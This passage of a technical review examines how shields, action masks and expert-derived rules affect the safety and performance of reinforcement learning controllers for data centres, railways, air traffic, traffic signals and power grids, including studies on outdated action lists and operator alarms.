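Shielding a data centre is easier, because a single temperature can represent the safety of the whole hall. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control*, trained an agent to save power while keeping the air in a simulated hall below 32 °C. The agent sets the temperature and flow of the cold air supply every 15 minutes.

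With penalties alone, learning was far from safe. The agents exceeded the limit up to more than a thousand times in 50 simulated days, sometimes by over 15 °C. Wang and colleagues therefore had the agent first imitate a conventional controller. This prevented violations for three days, until the agent began to explore. They then added a correction based on a physical model. In its simplest form, the hall temperature settles at

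hall temperature = supply temperature + k × P/f

where P is the heat from the computers, f is the air flow, and k is a constant fitted to past records. Suppose the supply air is at 20 °C, k × P is 100 and the agent proposes a flow of 8 kg per second. The model predicts 32.5 °C. The program then looks for the smallest change that brings the prediction down to 32 °C, which is to cool the supply air by about 0.15 °C and raise the flow by about 0.23 kg per second.

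The records came from a conventional controller and contained only safe states, so a neural network trained on them made poor predictions for unsafe states. The physical model's predictions were better, because heat follows the same law above 32 °C as below it. Its more advanced versions also calculate how the temperature changes within the 15 minutes. The most conservative version bases its predictions on the steepest rise in the computers' power use recorded from the same starting level.

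Wang and colleagues tested these versions in simulation with the recorded workload of a real data centre with 4,000 servers:

| Controller | Average power (kW) | Violations | Median excess (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 110.7 | Not given | Not given |
| Agent with penalties only | 79.5 | 3,446 | 4.46 |
| Agent with correction, constant load assumed | 81.3 | 42 | 0.65 |
| Agent with correction, steepest recorded rise assumed | 82.2 | 18 | 0.34 |

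The most cautious correction removed more than 99% of the violations. With it, the agent used about 3% more power than with penalties alone, but still about a quarter less than the conventional controller. Eighteen violations remained because the steepest recorded rise is only an estimate of the worst case and the model is approximate. Wang and colleagues say it is difficult to guarantee that all violations are eliminated, and they suggest a standby cooling unit that would start whenever the temperature came close to the limit.

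With a simpler workload, a safeguard that took over only after the temperature had exceeded the limit allowed hundreds of violations in 50 days, compared with five for the correction that assumed a constant load. A learned linear correction of the kind that Dalal and colleagues proposed also allowed hundreds. Acting in advance helped, but the correction also needed a model that stayed accurate near the limit.

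### Do shields make agents too cautious?

A shield blocks every action it cannot verify as safe, including some that are safe. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overly conservative shield would keep an autonomous car parked at the roadside forever. Too much caution can even defeat its purpose by leaving the agent with no permitted action. In the town example, this would happen at step 3 if the shield always required 10 MW of spare capacity. The line would carry at least 95 MW by then, although it would never need to exceed its limit.

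*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh et al., 2025) gives the strongest reply, a proof that a sufficiently permissive shield does not lower the performance an agent can eventually reach. The best safe policy never takes an action that would make a later violation unavoidable. If the shield blocks only such actions, it never interferes with that policy, and an agent training behind the shield can still learn it. In simulated robot tasks, the shielded agents committed no violations during training and finished with results at least as good as unshielded agents.

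The theorem compares the agent with the best safe policy, so an operator who requires safety may still lose some performance. It also requires a shield that permits nearly all safe actions, which is hard to build for a grid when nobody can calculate its control-invariant set exactly. Oh and colleagues recommend using the most permissive shield available, which is sensible even when the theorem does not strictly apply.

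Some evidence suggests that learned shields can also avoid needless interventions. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) used the same learned shield with a good robot policy and a poor one. The shield let the good policy work without unnecessary overrides and made the poor one safer.

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) found that the smallest possible corrections kept the robot close to the danger and left considerably more risk, without a measurable gain in completed tasks. The robot completed substantially more tasks when it retreated after an intervention than when it held still. These results are consistent with the trouble Krasowski and colleagues had with projection at the edge of the safe set. On a grid, the equivalent of retreating would be to bring the line loading well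 below the limit before returning control to the agent.

*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering* proposes that the shield intervene less in conditions familiar to the agent and more in unfamiliar ones. This works only if low confidence signals danger. A grid agent can be confident and wrong, for instance if a fault has changed the grid in a way its observations do not show.

### Can the shield come off after training?

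An agent that always trains behind a shield may never learn to avoid danger by itself. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) recommends filtering the agent's actions during training because this prevents violations and concentrates its experience on safe states. It also warns that the agent may come to depend on the filter and perform badly without it. Van der Sar and colleagues' grid agents had a similar problem when run without the rules they had trained with.

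*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) designs for this dependence by pairing each robot policy with the same filter in training and in operation. Because training includes the consequences of every override, the policy learns tactics that rarely trigger one. This is reasonable if the filter is as dependable as the rest of the control system. On a grid, the filter needs current measurements and a working flow calculation, and both are most likely to fail during a major disturbance.

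An agent that is fairly safe even without its shield would therefore be useful. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that ordinary training behind a shield does not produce one, because the guarantee applies to the corrected actions and not to the policy that proposed them. The paper's method alternates between training steps that improve performance and steps that move the policy's own outputs towards the safe region. The outputs then approach safety on the states used in training. This result does not extend to other states, so a grid operator would still need the shield for unfamiliar faults.

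## What has been found in rail, air and road traffic control?

On a transport network, it is often easy to check whether an action breaks a safety rule. A signal controller can look up whether two green lights conflict in a short table, while a grid operator has to calculate the flow on every line. Transport control is difficult because many trains or aircraft share the network, and whether one can move safely may depend on what the others do next.

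Most of the evidence comes from railways. For air and road traffic, descriptions of restrictions are easier to find than measurements of their effects. All the results come from simulators, even where researchers modelled a real line or street. The AI4REALNET project's position paper, *AI for the operation of critical infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024), pairs Grid2Op with two transport simulators, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic.

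### How Flatland works

The Swiss Federal Railways and the competition platform AIcrowd built Flatland, a simplified railway simulator, to test ideas faster than a full simulation allows. *Flatland-RL* (Mohanty, Nygren and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a grid of cells, each with room for one train. A cell can contain plain track, a crossing or a switch. At every step, each train can go forward, turn left or right, stop, or carry on as before. Trains either run at full speed or stand still.

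The limit of one train per cell imitates real signalling, which divides the track into blocks and admits one train to each. The simulator does not allow a move into an occupied cell, so an agent in Flatland can cause a deadlock but not a collision. Trains cannot reverse on open track, so two that meet head-on on a single track stay there for the rest of the episode, and others get stuck behind them. Random breakdowns can also turn a workable plan into a deadlock.

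### Deciding only at switches

A train never has more than two ways out of a cell, and between switches it has only one. The agent could still stop the train there, but the simulator already does so when the next cell is occupied. Choosing to stop is useful mainly just before a switch, to let another train through. An agent that decides in every cell therefore makes many decisions that hardly matter. Under the usual restriction, the train moves forward automatically and the agent decides only at or near a switch. As with the activation threshold on a power grid, the agent acts only in certain states, but here the track layout defines those states exactly.

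In *Improving Sample Efficiency and Multi-Agent Communication in RL-based Train Rescheduling*, Roost, Meier and colleagues (2020) report preliminary results on a map of 100 × 100 cells with 14 trains. The share of trains that arrived rose from 44.5% to 82.9% when the agents made decisions only at switches.

They also explain why needless decisions can be harmful. In Flatland, one wrong move can block many trains, and policy gradient methods choose actions at random according to learned probabilities. If each of ten trains takes its best action with a probability of 90%, the chance that at least one does something else is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With 80 trains, that chance would be 55% even if each took its best action with a probability of 99%.

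Mohanty and colleagues found no such benefit. They trained agents on maps of 25 × 25 cells with five trains, using PPO and a form of Q-learning called Ape-X. Some agents skipped cells where they had no choice to make. Others had an action mask that removed impossible turns and the redundant "carry on" action. The table shows the average share of trains that arrived in the test episodes, over three training runs.

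| Algorithm | Standard agent | With action mask | Skipping cells without a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.3% | 80.5% | 82.7% |
| Ape-X | 80.9% | Not tested | 79.7% |

The differences are much smaller than the variation between the PPO runs, whose standard deviations were between 6 and 10 percentage points. The restricted agents did not learn noticeably faster either.

Map size may explain why the two groups disagree. Trains on a larger map probably travel further between switches, so there are more empty decisions to remove. The groups also used different learning algorithms and networks. There was little for the mask to remove, because an agent in Flatland has only five actions and an impossible one counts as "carry on". Masks helped far more in the µRTS game, where most selections were invalid.

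Mohanty and colleagues got their best result, 86.0%, by using expert knowledge to supply training data, without forbidding any action. A quarter of the data came from the solutions of a conventional planning program. However, these agents trained for a billion steps, compared with 15 million for the standard ones, so the planner's solutions may not be the only reason for the better result.

### Limiting how many trains depart

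Deadlocks become more likely as more trains enter the network. *Flatland Competition 2020* (Laurent, Watson et al., 2021) reports that the best reinforcement learning teams all limited the number of trains on the map at the same time. These teams also masked cells where a train has no choice to make, during training, testing or both.

The best learning team, JBR_HSE, first trained its agents without a limit, then trained a classifier to predict whether each train would reach its destination. A train could depart only if the predicted probability exceeded a threshold, which started at 0.92 and fell gradually during the episode. Another team, MARMot-Lab-NUS, added a rule modelled on traffic lights, under which only one train at a time could enter a cluster of adjacent switches. The team considered this the most effective part of its design.

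| Team | Method | Score | Trains that arrived | Test maps attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An_Old_Driver | Planning, no learning | 297.5 | 98.6% | 363 |
| JBR_HSE | Learning, departure classifier | 214.2 | 78.5% | 336 |
| Netcetera | Learning, priorities between trains | 181.5 | 88.1% | 229 |
| MARMot-Lab-NUS | Learning, one train per cluster | 127.9 | 66.4% | 230 |

The maps became harder as the test went on, so the arrival rates of teams that attempted different numbers of maps are not directly comparable. JBR_HSE attempted over a hundred more maps than Netcetera, whose members thought their agents were too cautious on large maps. As in the grid competitions, the ranking cannot be used to isolate the effect of one rule.

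The winning program relies on expert knowledge and uses no learning. It orders the trains by priority and plans a path for each that avoids the paths already planned. It then replans groups of trains to shorten the total travel time. When a train breaks down, the program replans the trains due to pass the same switches and crossings after it. It also holds some trains back at the start, which Laurent and colleagues say may prevent severe congestion.

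Penalties are a risky substitute for a departure rule. Laurent and colleagues warn that agents can learn never to enter the network if the penalties are too strict. The µRTS agents with the heaviest penalties failed in much the same way.

### A separate agent for departures

*Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to treat departures separately. In Flatland, the same "forward" action makes a train depart and moves it along the track. Fewer than 15% of the forward actions in the paper's sample were departures. A single policy therefore has few examples from which to learn when a train should leave, although this decision may matter more than any later turn.

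The Maze-Flatland system uses two policies. One decides whether a waiting train departs, based on how busy the network is and where the train's likely paths would conflict with other trains. It makes no decision before the scheduled departure time or when the train can no longer arrive before the episode ends. The other policy decides whether a moving train follows its planned route, takes an alternative or stops. An action mask limits it to moves that are feasible in the current cell, given the track and nearby conflicts.

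Castagna and colleagues tested the system with 7 to 80 trains, on 50 random maps at each of five difficulty levels. With 80 trains, about half arrived and no more than four on average ended up in a deadlock. They report that this was nearly twice as many arrivals as with the other methods, which included the 2020 winner's approach and an earlier learning agent. Many of the remaining trains never departed, which keeps the tracks clear but would mean cancellations on a real railway.

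They attribute the older methods' poor results to running every train at full speed. This shortens the episodes, so about 64 of the 80 trains are active at once, compared with 46 when speeds vary. But Laurent and colleagues also describe trains in the 2020 competition as moving one cell per step, so it is not entirely clear why the winning approach did so much worse here.

Castagna and colleagues replaced each of the two policies in turn with a greedy rule to separate their contributions. With up to ten trains, the system with greedy departures did as well as the full version. In heavier traffic, it had about as many deadlocks as a fully greedy system. The system with learned departures and greedy routing had fewer deadlocks, mainly because more trains stayed off the network. The departure policy is therefore most useful when the network is crowded. The experiment does not show what the mask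 contributed, because every version used it.

### When one train's safe move depends on another's

Suppose two trains wait at opposite ends of a single track. Each can enter or wait, and they deadlock only if both enter. An action mask computed separately for each train has to forbid entering, because the other train might enter too, so both trains wait forever. A mask computed on the assumption that the other train will wait lets both trains in.

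A central shield could check combinations of actions instead of single actions, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of trains. If 80 trains each have two possible actions, there are 2⁸⁰ combinations, or about 10²⁴.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) proposes a solution based on promises between the agents, called contracts. In the example, the second train could promise to wait until the first has passed, and the first train's mask could then permit it to enter. Before training, a program checks all the promises together by searching for states in which every agent has at least one permitted action and every combination of permitted actions leads to another such state. These states form a control-invariant set with the added condition that each agent must be able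 to choose its action without knowing what the others choose.

Adalat and colleagues prove that the agents never violate the safety requirement if the starting state is in the set, the model is correct and each agent can determine which of its actions are permitted. During training, a second learning program tries different verified contracts and favours those that bring the most reward. It switches contracts only between episodes, so the proof still applies.

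Flatland was one of six simulated tasks in their tests. In three of the others, ordinary masks for each agent could not enforce the chosen safety requirement. Where such masks worked, contracts led to higher rewards, approaching those of a shielded central agent that controlled all the agents. The drawback is that agents cannot learn the best safe behaviour if the search finds no contract that permits it. In the largest tests, the program examined up to 12,001 contracts and verified at most 390.

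### One dispatcher for all trains

The problem of simultaneous moves disappears if a single agent decides for one train at a time. Zhang, D'Ariano and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to reschedule platforms*, use such an agent to assign delayed trains to platforms and to the routes that lead in and out of a station. When a train takes route r at time τ, the program blocks every conflicting route r′ until

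τ + γ(r, r′)

where γ is the required interval between the two routes. If a train takes one route at 10:00 and a conflicting route needs an interval of three minutes, that route becomes available at 10:03. The program also checks that the platform is free. The agent assigns probabilities only to the available routes and, in most situations, to postponing the decision. Because the program knows every assignment made so far, it can calculate exactly which routes conflict.

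In *Train timetable rescheduling considering potential train operation conflicts*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a PPO agent to reschedule trains on the Wuhan–Guangzhou high-speed line after a disturbance. A rule takes possible conflicts between trains into account when selecting actions. They credit this rule with reducing the average delay by 27.2%, the clearest recent figure for the value of such rules. The complete method came within 4% of the optimum on average and took about four seconds. This would be fast enough for the emergencies that Mussi and colleagues describe, in which dispatchers often have only minutes to decide.

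A dispatcher for a whole line has far more options than a single train in Flatland, which may be why the rule helped here when masking did not help Mohanty and colleagues. *Reinforcement learning for train timetable rescheduling under perturbation* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) also describes a large action space in which few actions are legal, and handles it with a module that detects and avoids conflicts. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Dispatching Policy in Real-Time Train Timetable Rescheduling* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses a small set of good actions so that the agent wastes less training on invalid ones, which is also the purpose of reduced action sets on power grids.

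### Keeping aircraft apart

BlueSky is an open-source air traffic simulator that reports the state of every aircraft at each step and accepts commands such as a change of altitude. Its built-in system for keeping aircraft apart supports several methods of resolving conflicts. *Multi-UAV Conflict Resolution with Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives this as a reason for using BlueSky, since different methods can be tested on the same traffic.

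Learning agents in BlueSky usually control speed or altitude. In *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller* (2019), every 12 seconds the agents choose speed changes and the program checks the distances between aircraft. *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (2020) continues this approach and runs many copies of BlueSky in parallel, because the simulator was not built for the many trials that learning requires.

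The minimum distance between aircraft seems ideal for an action mask, but experiments comparing the same agent with and without such a mask are hard to find. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023) instead penalizes violations in a simplified simulation with a minimum horizontal separation of 1,000 m. The agent receives −100 for violating this minimum, −10 for keeping the distance but not returning to its original path, and 100 for keeping the distance and returning to the path.

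These rewards favour surprisingly risky behaviour. Suppose each encounter earns exactly one of the three rewards, and the agent can either miss its path safely or try to return to it with a probability p of violating the distance. Trying has an expected reward of 100(1 − p) − 100p = 100 − 200p, which exceeds the −10 for missing the path whenever p is below 0.55. An agent that maximised expected reward would therefore try even when a violation was slightly more likely than not. A heavier penalty would lower the 0.55 threshold but never bring it to zero, whereas a correct mask would rule out the attempt.

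A correct mask is harder to write than the simple distance rule suggests. *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (2025) uses BlueSky to simulate small aircraft over South Austin, Texas. The aircraft fly in corridors with five altitude layers 500 feet apart, and they lose separation when they come within 150 m of each other. Since 500 feet is about 152 m, two aircraft flying level in different layers are always far enough apart.

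Suppose two aircraft in the same layer approach each other on parallel tracks 100 m apart. If both stay level, they lose separation. If one climbs to the next layer and the other stays level, they pass about 182 m apart. If both climb or both descend, they again pass 100 m apart. A mask that must be safe whatever the other aircraft does would therefore forbid climbing, descending and staying level, which leaves no action. A convention could solve this, such as having the eastbound aircraft climb while the westbound one stays level. It would work like the contracts between trains.

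### Traffic lights

At a junction, the agent chooses which traffic movements get a green light. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) uses a standard scheme with eight phases, each of which gives green to one movement. The phases are split into two groups of four, called rings, which run in parallel. This gives 16 possible pairs of phases, one from each ring, but the agent can choose only from the eight pairs that don't give green to conflicting movements.

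An action mask then enforces the timing. Each green must last a minimum time, and a yellow and a red clearance interval must follow before conflicting traffic can go. In *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which simulates a real road corridor, the only permitted action during the minimum green and these intervals is to keep the current phase.

The mask can also restrict the agent's choices for reasons beyond safety at one junction. In *A Hierarchical Signal Coordination and Control System* (2025), a separate module coordinates neighbouring junctions and decides which phases each may use. The agent at each junction then chooses among the allowed phases based on arriving traffic, queue length and average speed.

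*Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) masks some phase changes because they would seem odd to drivers. For example, once the east–west traffic clears, the signal begins to change in favour of the north–south traffic. More cars then arrive from the east and west, and the agent switches back to them before the north–south traffic has had its turn. This change is possible and safe, and might even reduce the total delay, but the mask restricts the agent so that people will accept the system.

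There is little evidence on how these rules affect delay and training time. They clearly can cause delay. If one car on a side street needs four seconds of green, a ten-second minimum holds up the main road for six seconds longer than necessary. But no road authority would let an agent run without the minimum, so more useful experiments would compare a mask with penalties during training, or a fixed order of phases with a free one.

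Timing rules can at least save computing time. *Integrating Transit Signal Priority into Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control* (2024) simulates two junctions and normally lets the agents decide every second. When neither junction can change its phase, the program skips ahead to the moment when one of them can. If one has seven seconds of minimum green left and the other has four, the next decision comes after four seconds. The same shortcut is possible when trains are between switches.

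### What this means for grid control

The four kinds of network differ in how much of the safety requirement a simple check can cover:

| Network | What a simple check can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Road signals | No conflicting greens, and correct timing | Delay, and drivers who ignore the lights |
| Air traffic | Whether two aircraft are far enough apart now | Where the other aircraft will go next |
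| Railways | Whether the next section of track is free | Whether trains will later block each other |
| Power grids | Whether a substation is in its cooldown or a consumer is cut off | Line flows after the action and after the next fault |

Traffic signals allow the strongest guarantee. The mask needs only the current phase and how long it has lasted, both of which the controller sets. If the table of conflicts is correct and the equipment works, even an untrained agent can't show two conflicting greens, however heavy the traffic. No comparable table exists for a power grid, where the effect of a split depends on the flows at the time.

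On railways, the basic safety rule is also exact, and signalling enforces it independently of the agent. Researchers add restrictions mostly to keep traffic moving. Holding trains back can reduce deadlocks, but holding back every train would prevent all deadlocks without moving any traffic. An operator therefore has to check arrivals and cancellations as well as deadlocks, just as a grid operator has to check what an agent did to keep the lines within their limits.

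Most grid agents avoid the problem of simultaneous moves because each controls a whole grid alone and changes one substation at a time. The problem could arise if engineers give each substation or region its own agent to keep the number of actions manageable. Splitting two substations at once may overload a line even if each split is safe alone, and a mask that checks the splits separately would permit both. De Mol and colleagues' coordinator avoids this by choosing one proposal per step. Without a coordinator, the agents would need something like the verified promises that Adalat and colleagues use for trains.

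## What happens when the expert's rules are incomplete, wrong or out of date?

Engineers base a restriction on the grid they know, the scenarios they have simulated and the habits of the experts they consult. When the grid changes, or an emergency arises that nobody simulated, the restricted agent may lack an action it needs or still be allowed one that is no longer safe.

### A new line and an old list

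Suppose a substation connects four lines. Lines A and B bring 70 and 90 MW from two wind farms, and lines C and D carry this power to a city. C and D can each carry up to 120 MW. When all four lines share one busbar, C takes 80% of the power because its route has less resistance, so it carries 128 MW and is overloaded. A greedy search finds that moving A and C to a second busbar removes the overload. C then carries the 70 MW from A, and D carries the 90 MW from B. The engineers put this action on the agent's short list.

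A year later, the operator connects a third wind farm through a new line, E, which brings another 40 MW. The stored action doesn't include E, so E stays on the first busbar with B and D.

| Situation | Arrangement | Flow on C (MW) | Flow on D (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before line E | One busbar | 128 | 32 |
| Before line E | A and C moved | 70 | 90 |
| With line E | One busbar | 160 | 40 |
| With line E | A and C moved | 70 | 130 |
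| With line E | B and D moved | 110 | 90 |

The old action now overloads D. An agent that simulates its options might still choose it, because 130 MW is better than 160 MW. If the overload lasts, D disconnects automatically, and the wind farms on B and E lose their only connection to the grid.

Moving B and D instead would solve the problem, but the engineers had removed that action as a duplicate. Before the new line was added, it produced the same split as another action, with the busbars swapped. Now that E is on the first busbar, the two splits are different. The fifth line doubles the number of usable arrangements at this substation from 8 to 16, and the actions on the old list can reach at most half of them.

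A shield helps only if its model is up to date. With last year's model, it predicts 90 MW on D and allows the old action. With a current model, it blocks that action, but the agent has no better action on its list. The agent's neural network may also need rebuilding, because an ordinary network has no input for the loading of line E.

### Remedies that take several steps

A list can also be incomplete from the start, since a greedy search tends to leave out actions that help only in combination. Even when the list includes all of those actions, an agent that evaluates actions one at a time may never combine them.

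In the 2021 competition, the two best agents both drew on actions from an earlier winning agent. According to Marot and colleagues, the winner looked for sequences of up to four actions and simulated the most promising ones, while the runner-up was closer to a greedy agent and chose from a curated list. In one simulated January week, the runner-up made a long series of changes during an attack, and its grid blacked out on the third day. The winner got past that point with a sequence of four actions and lasted almost to the end of the week. This is only one episode, and the opponent may have attacked different lines in the two runs. Searching for sequences also takes more computation, and it cannot find a remedy that includes an action missing from the list.

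### When a habit becomes a rule

Some rules are wrong because they come from untested habits. On the simulated 118-substation grid, an agent that only reconnected lines whenever possible survived for less time than one that did nothing, even though reconnecting lines sounds prudent. Such errors are hard to spot when the designers of an action list have not recorded why they chose each action.

Müller, Böcking and Färber (2022), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning by Identifying Comprehensible Constraints in Expert Demonstrations*, tried to extract rules from an expert's behaviour, so that people could at least read and check them. They recorded 15,000 steps of the expert at work and used a standard algorithm to turn the records into a decision tree. The tree uses a series of yes-or-no tests to sort states into groups in which the expert mostly did the same thing. Each path through the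 tree becomes a rule. On a power grid, a rule might be "if line 5 is above 95% of its limit and line 7 is in service, split substation 16".

Müller and colleagues filtered rules by support and confidence. A rule's support is the share of recorded states to which it applies, and its confidence is the share of those states in which the expert took the action that the rule prescribes. The filtered set kept only rules with a support above 0.5%, or 75 states, and a confidence above 95%. When the agent's action breaks a rule, a safety layer replaces it with the prescribed action, but it leaves the agent's action unchanged if no rule applies.

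The tests used three simulated tasks, and the "experts" were trained agents, not people. In the first task, balancing a pole on a cart, an untrained agent earned between 8 and 95 points per episode. With the unfiltered rules, it sometimes matched the expert, and even in its weak episodes it earned about 167 points. The rules also helped an agent land a spacecraft, though less reliably. They did not help with making a two-legged robot walk, a task that the expert itself had failed to master.

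In the landing task, the rules copied the expert's bad habit of always aiming for the landing pad, even from far away. They forced the untrained agent into the same risky manoeuvres, which it could not complete, and it crashed where it might have landed safely elsewhere. In the pole task, some rules seem to have recorded only the expert's style. As new agents learned the task, they came to follow the filtered rules about 95% of the time, but they broke the unfiltered ones more often, probably because they had found a different way to balance the pole.

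Filtering creates a different problem for a power grid, because it removes rules for rare situations. With a minimum support of 0.5%, a year of grid records would yield no rule for any type of emergency that lasted less than about 44 hours in total. Müller and colleagues suggest recording only critical situations, which dispatchers could act out on a training simulator. This would take dispatchers' time, and the rules would still apply only to the grid they trained on. Müller and colleagues also say that a guarantee against wrong decisions requires demonstrations of every critical state, and that only the expert can judge whether any are missing.

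### Running the search again

The most direct way to update an outdated list is to repeat the search on a model that includes the new line. For a thousand overloads on the 36-substation grid, this takes at least two days with a greedy search and would take about three weeks with Lehna and colleagues' N-1 search over ten lines, unless the engineers spread the work over many processors. They would also need new scenarios that include the third wind farm, and would then have to retrain the agent for the new list and probably retune it.

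This effort is reasonable for a new line, which takes years to build. It is much less practical for maintenance, which can take different lines out of service from one day to the next. A program like Dogoulis and Cordy's can handle such changes by choosing the candidates again in each state, but after a major change, engineers still have to retrain the neural network that predicts line loadings. ExpertOp4Grid has no network to retrain and needs only a current model of the grid.

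Adapting the list makes it harder to check. Engineers can examine all 208 actions on a fixed list before the agent goes into service. If the list changes with the state, they have to check the program that generates it, including what it produces in states that nobody has seen yet.

Knowing which old remedies still work when conditions change would also help. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023) had an agent plan bus splits for one set of forecasts on the simulated 118-substation grid. They then reran the plans with all wind power raised or lowered by 10%, or with wind power raised by 25% in one half of the grid and lowered by 25% in the other. More than 75% of the actions still reduced overloads compared with doing nothing, but a small share made them much worse, with results that Fuxjäger and colleagues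 say could be disastrous.

Only the weather changed in the experiments, so their figures don't apply to a grid with a new line, but engineers could use the same method there. Running a few hundred listed actions on the updated model would take little computation and would identify the most dangerous ones, but not the actions missing from the list. In the example, the old action would even count as a success, because the overload on D is smaller than the one on C would have been.

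### Asking for help

An agent can also alert a dispatcher when it runs out of good options. The 2021 competition tested this with alarms. To stop agents from raising alarms constantly, Marot and colleagues gave each one an attention budget representing the time a human operator could spare. Each alarm used one point, and the agent regained 1.5 points per day, up to a maximum of three. An alarm counted only if the agent raised it between ten minutes and an hour before a blackout, with 35 minutes being ideal. The agent also had to identify which of three regions was in trouble.

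The best agent failed in eight of the 24 simulated weeks and gave a valid warning before five of those failures. In the other three, its last alarm came ten minutes before the blackout, too late for an operator to study the problem. The runner-up also failed eight times and gave four valid warnings. Judging from the published scores, only one of these nine warnings was for the right region.

The winner raised 0.63 alarms per day, or about 80 over the whole test. Some of the alarms not followed by a blackout may have concerned real problems that the agent then solved, but they would still have interrupted a dispatcher.

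Marot and colleagues also tried two alarm rules of their own on 24 simulated months. The basic rule raises an alarm when one line is out of service and another is overloaded. The extended rule also simulates the loss of each line the opponent might attack. They tested each rule with an agent that does nothing and with an expert agent that simulates actions and takes the best one, but neither agent completed any of the months.

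| Agent | Valid warnings, basic rule | Valid warnings, extended rule |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 14 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Simulates and acts | 10 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The more capable agent's failures were harder to predict, so an operator would get less reliable warnings from it. It solved the simple problems, so its remaining failures had more complicated causes. It also used its attention budget on alarms about overloads that it could handle.

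None of these rules checks whether the grid has moved outside the range in which engineers tested the agent. In the line E example, the winner's own rule would probably still work, because it raised an alarm when no sequence of actions relieved the overload, and no action on the old list brings both C and D within their limits. But the agent would need an up-to-date simulator to detect that the old actions fail.

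### Recommending instead of acting

Fuxjäger and colleagues propose that the agent only recommend actions and leave the decision to a person. When a program monitoring the grid predicts an overload, the agent searches for single actions or sequences that would relieve it and shows the dispatcher a ranked list. The list also takes into account whether the grid would survive the loss of a further line. The dispatcher tests the candidates in a flow calculation and chooses one. The program carries it out only after the dispatcher confirms it.

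The agent takes less than three seconds to produce its list. Dispatchers usually have between several hours and a few minutes to act, so this leaves most of the time for their own checks. They can also set how strongly the agent should prefer bus splitting to redispatch. Fuxjäger and colleagues tested this setting in day-ahead planning, on about 245 simulated days with overloads:

| Plan | Overload remaining (doing nothing = 100%) | Switching (bus splitting only = 100%) | Redispatch (redispatch only = 100%) |
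|---|---|---|---|
| Redispatch only | 0.68% | 0% | 100% |
| Equal preference | 0.39% | 57% | 20% |
| Bus splitting only | 5.20% | 100% | 0% |

If the list of bus splits is missing one that is needed, the dispatcher can still relieve the line through redispatch, which does not depend on the list but costs more.

A person can catch a bad recommendation by testing it, but may not notice that a better option is missing. With line E in service, a dispatcher who tested moving A and C would see that it leaves D at 130 MW. Someone who knows the substation might then think of moving B and D, if there is time and the program lets them test their own ideas.

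*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, a tool already in use in a transmission operator's control room. It recommends ways to prevent overloads during the next 24 hours and leaves the decision to operators. It offers several plans and shows the advantages and disadvantages of each, which should make operators less likely to accept or reject its advice without thinking. GridOptions finds these plans by mathematical optimisation rather than reinforcement learning, so its use is not evidence that restricted agents are ready for the same job.

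Operators cannot yet enter their own actions in GridOptions and compare them with the recommended ones. Leyli-abadi and colleagues list this feature as a possible improvement, along with alerts when the tool recommends an action for the first time. The tool also needs estimates of how uncertain and how robust its plans are. Leyli-abadi and colleagues distinguish three ways of sharing control: the person decides with AI support, the person and the AI both make decisions, or the AI acts by itself under human direction. GridOptions uses only the first, and they want it shown to work that way before anyone tries the others.

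### AI4REALNET and AINETUS

AI4REALNET, the project behind ExpertAgent and DeepQExpert, studies all three ways of sharing control for power grids, railways and air traffic. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with about €4 million in EU funding. The Portuguese research institute INESC TEC coordinates it, and the transmission operators RTE and TenneT take part.

In its report for the year to September 2025, CORDIS says that "adaptive action-space reduction", together with other methods that combine expert knowledge and learning, made the systems easier to interpret. The claim does not cover safety or survival time, and CORDIS does not explain how the reduction adapts or give performance figures. A list that adapts to the current state would fix the problem with line E only if the program behind it also used a current model of the grid.

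The project has also worked on measuring epistemic uncertainty, which is high when a model has seen little data like the present case. This comes closer than an overload alarm to detecting an unfamiliar grid. For testing, the researchers have defined 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, and built programs that simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures.

AINETUS is the project's open-source successor for power grids. LF Energy, a foundation for open-source energy software, hosts it. The software combines learning agents, a module that predicts when an agent will fail, and an interface that gives operators suggestions. It currently handles overloads, and its developers plan to add voltage control and alarm management. Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that the software is now available to users worldwide.

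It is less clear how far testing has got, and no public report describes a trial on a working grid. In a presentation to LF Energy, Bessa said that the partners had tested the components within the project and planned to combine them on a computer at RTE in April 2026. He announced releases for March 2026, September 2026 and March 2027, but there is no public confirmation that the first two appeared on schedule. According to LF Energy's project page, AINETUS is in the foundation's "Sandbox" stage for young projects, and its detailed roadmap is still being prepared. The page advises transmission operators to validate the agents in Grid2Op before using them.

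Operators also need to be able to find out why a system acted as it did. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that uneven results and a lack of auditable records are holding back wider use of AI by utilities. For a restricted agent, a useful record would include the action list or mask in force at the time, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the agent rejected a better action or was barred from taking it.

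### What the EU AI Act requires

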